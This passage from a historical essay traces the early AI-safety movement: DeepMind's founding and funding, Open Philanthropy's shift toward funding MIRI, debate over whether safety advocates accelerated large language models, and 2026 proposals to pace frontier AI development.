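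Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Marcus Hutter, and in 2008 he argued with Yudkowsky about whether a group that insisted on safety first could win the race to build it. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit that year and used the trip to approach Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. Tallinn invested as well. By 2012 DeepMind had raised several million dollars, and Google bought it in 2014.

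Two men were therefore funding both an institute that wanted nobody to build general AI until it was safe and a company that wanted to build it. An investor could consistently do both, hoping to make the company more careful. But in 2012 Karnofsky had noted that Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and had found no public statement in which Thiel endorsed the institute's specific views.

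### The critic becomes a funder

Karnofsky changed his mind within a few years. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. He announced the change on 6 September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and gave a fuller account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he had treated the silence of AI experts as his most important evidence. He reasoned that if the institute's arguments were any good, somebody with the right expertise would have said so. Since nobody had, he thought the experts probably had strong objections that they weren't bothering to write down. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met people who worked in machine learning. Most of their colleagues hadn't thought about the question or were afraid of looking silly if they discussed it.

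Karnofsky thought Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* read like a clearer version of what the institute had been saying for years, and he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew a lot of praise, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. The published criticisms seemed weak, and nobody used the distinction between tools and agents. Early in 2015, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, organised a conference of AI researchers that convinced Karnofsky there were no strong hidden objections. He concluded that the question had no experts because no academic field was responsible for it.

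This was a reasonable change of mind, although the test didn't rule out other explanations. Neural networks had improved dramatically between 2012 and 2014, and as Selman's slides suggest, that alone might have made researchers more receptive. The same progress undermined Karnofsky's own argument. He now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, might make agents easier to build than tools, and that neural networks were much harder to inspect than he had assumed.

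In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after an unusually thorough review of its research. MIRI chose five recent results for the review. Four were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove, and the fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the papers with eight outside academics, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered. The advisers were unimpressed and compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

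MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, the reviews are weak evidence of how much progress it had made. The prediction was also awkward coming from a research group, because it left outsiders with no obvious way to judge that progress. Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year and gave a smaller sum, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement and partly in recognition of MIRI's early work in describing the problem.

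Larger grants came later:

| Year | Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year, with renewal likely |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Not stated |

These add up to about $14.6 million. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the total at over $14.7 million by July 2022, with about $1.6 million more from two other funds close to effective altruism. But Open Philanthropy gave about twice as much, $30 million, to OpenAI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the host later asked Karnofsky whether he regretted that grant. Measured in dollars, his conversion had its largest effect on a company building advanced AI.

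### Would people have worried anyway?

Minsky, Good and others had warned about machines with the wrong goals long before the institute existed, and films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made the idea familiar to millions. The researchers Selman described became concerned because their programs had started to work. Companies also have commercial reasons to want AI that does what customers ask. People would therefore probably have taken the danger seriously sometime in the 2010s even if Yudkowsky had chosen another field.

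There is good evidence, though, that his circle made it happen earlier. Open Philanthropy's review found that MIRI was writing about the problem in depth by 2001, when very few others were. Tallinn said that MIRI was the first group to alert him to it, and that the AI developers he spoke to weren't necessarily aware of it. In 2015, Karnofsky was surprised by how much of the attention had come from people in effective altruism. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes AI safety as growing from the hobbyhorse of "a few weird transhumanists" into a respectable, well-funded field with teams at leading laboratories and universities.

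Open Philanthropy thought that the undiplomatic communication of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety, or reluctant to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. If so, MIRI's early advocacy recruited some people and put off others, but nobody has counted either group.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that the early responses still shape how people describe the problem, because the debate follows Yudkowsky's 2001 division of superintelligences into friendly and hostile, according to the goals their makers give them. Even Selman recommends "Friendly AI by design" in his slides. Pueyo objects that this treats a political problem as a technical one. In his thought experiment, engineers have completely solved the alignment problem, and the machines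 serve companies that compete to grow. Companies that pay less to workers and owners can invest more, so they outgrow the rest, and eventually even the rich may lose out. The scenario assumes that governments hardly interfere, but it describes a danger that perfect obedience wouldn't remove, and that a group of economists or trade unionists might have considered first.

### Did the worriers speed up AI?

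In the 2011 discussion with Karnofsky and Tallinn, Amodei questioned Tallinn's comparison of safety work to defusing a bomb. He said there might be no bomb, or the actions meant to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Fifteen years later, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj accuses Amodei and others of setting off the bomb by trying to defuse it.

Part of the charge concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the model to give answers that the second program scores highly. Christiano, Amodei and colleagues developed the method to align AI with what people want, but it also turned language models from programs that continued a piece of text into assistants that millions of people would use. henryaj also blames effective altruists for showing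 that language models improve predictably with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. According to Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes, Amodei pressed OpenAI to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer on a single language model, GPT-3, although many researchers there doubted it would work and some wanted to go more gradually. He later left to co-found Anthropic, which also builds frontier models.

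henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, but doubts that anyone else would have spent so much on language models. Other companies were in fact making them bigger. Google released one with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion early in 2020. GPT-3 followed a few months later with 175 billion. Google researchers had also invented the transformer, the design that all three used. On this evidence, people worried about AI probably brought large language models forward by a year or several, but did not make the difference between having them and not having them.

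Similarly, Thiel's early money mattered to DeepMind, a small company with an unfashionable aim that other investors might have refused to fund. But Selman listed strong commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu among the causes of faster progress, and the neural networks behind that progress came mostly from academics with no connection to the extropians. Speeding up AI by a few years could still do serious harm if researchers would otherwise have learned in those years how to control it.

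### From haste to pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The wait would limit self-improvement to at most about four to six cycles a year. henryaj writes that the heads of nearly every leading laboratory now want to slow down or pause, but considers Hassabis's plan for a regulator, to which companies could submit their models voluntarily, far too weak.

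The documents only partly support tracing these proposals back to the Extropians list. Amodei knew the institute's arguments by 2011, when he said that its ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not "apply at all to what actually happens". In 2016 he helped to review its research. This shows contact, and perhaps some influence, but not that he got his views on pacing from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The employees who signed the letter may have done so for various reasons, including what they saw at work.

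The early responses to singularity predictions certainly shaped MIRI's research priorities. In 2000 Yudkowsky was aiming for a singularity by 2010 and argued that delay would only increase the danger. MIRI now says that its efforts to solve the alignment problem in time have failed, that human extinction is the default outcome, and that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the problem. Amodei, however, opposes a general pause.
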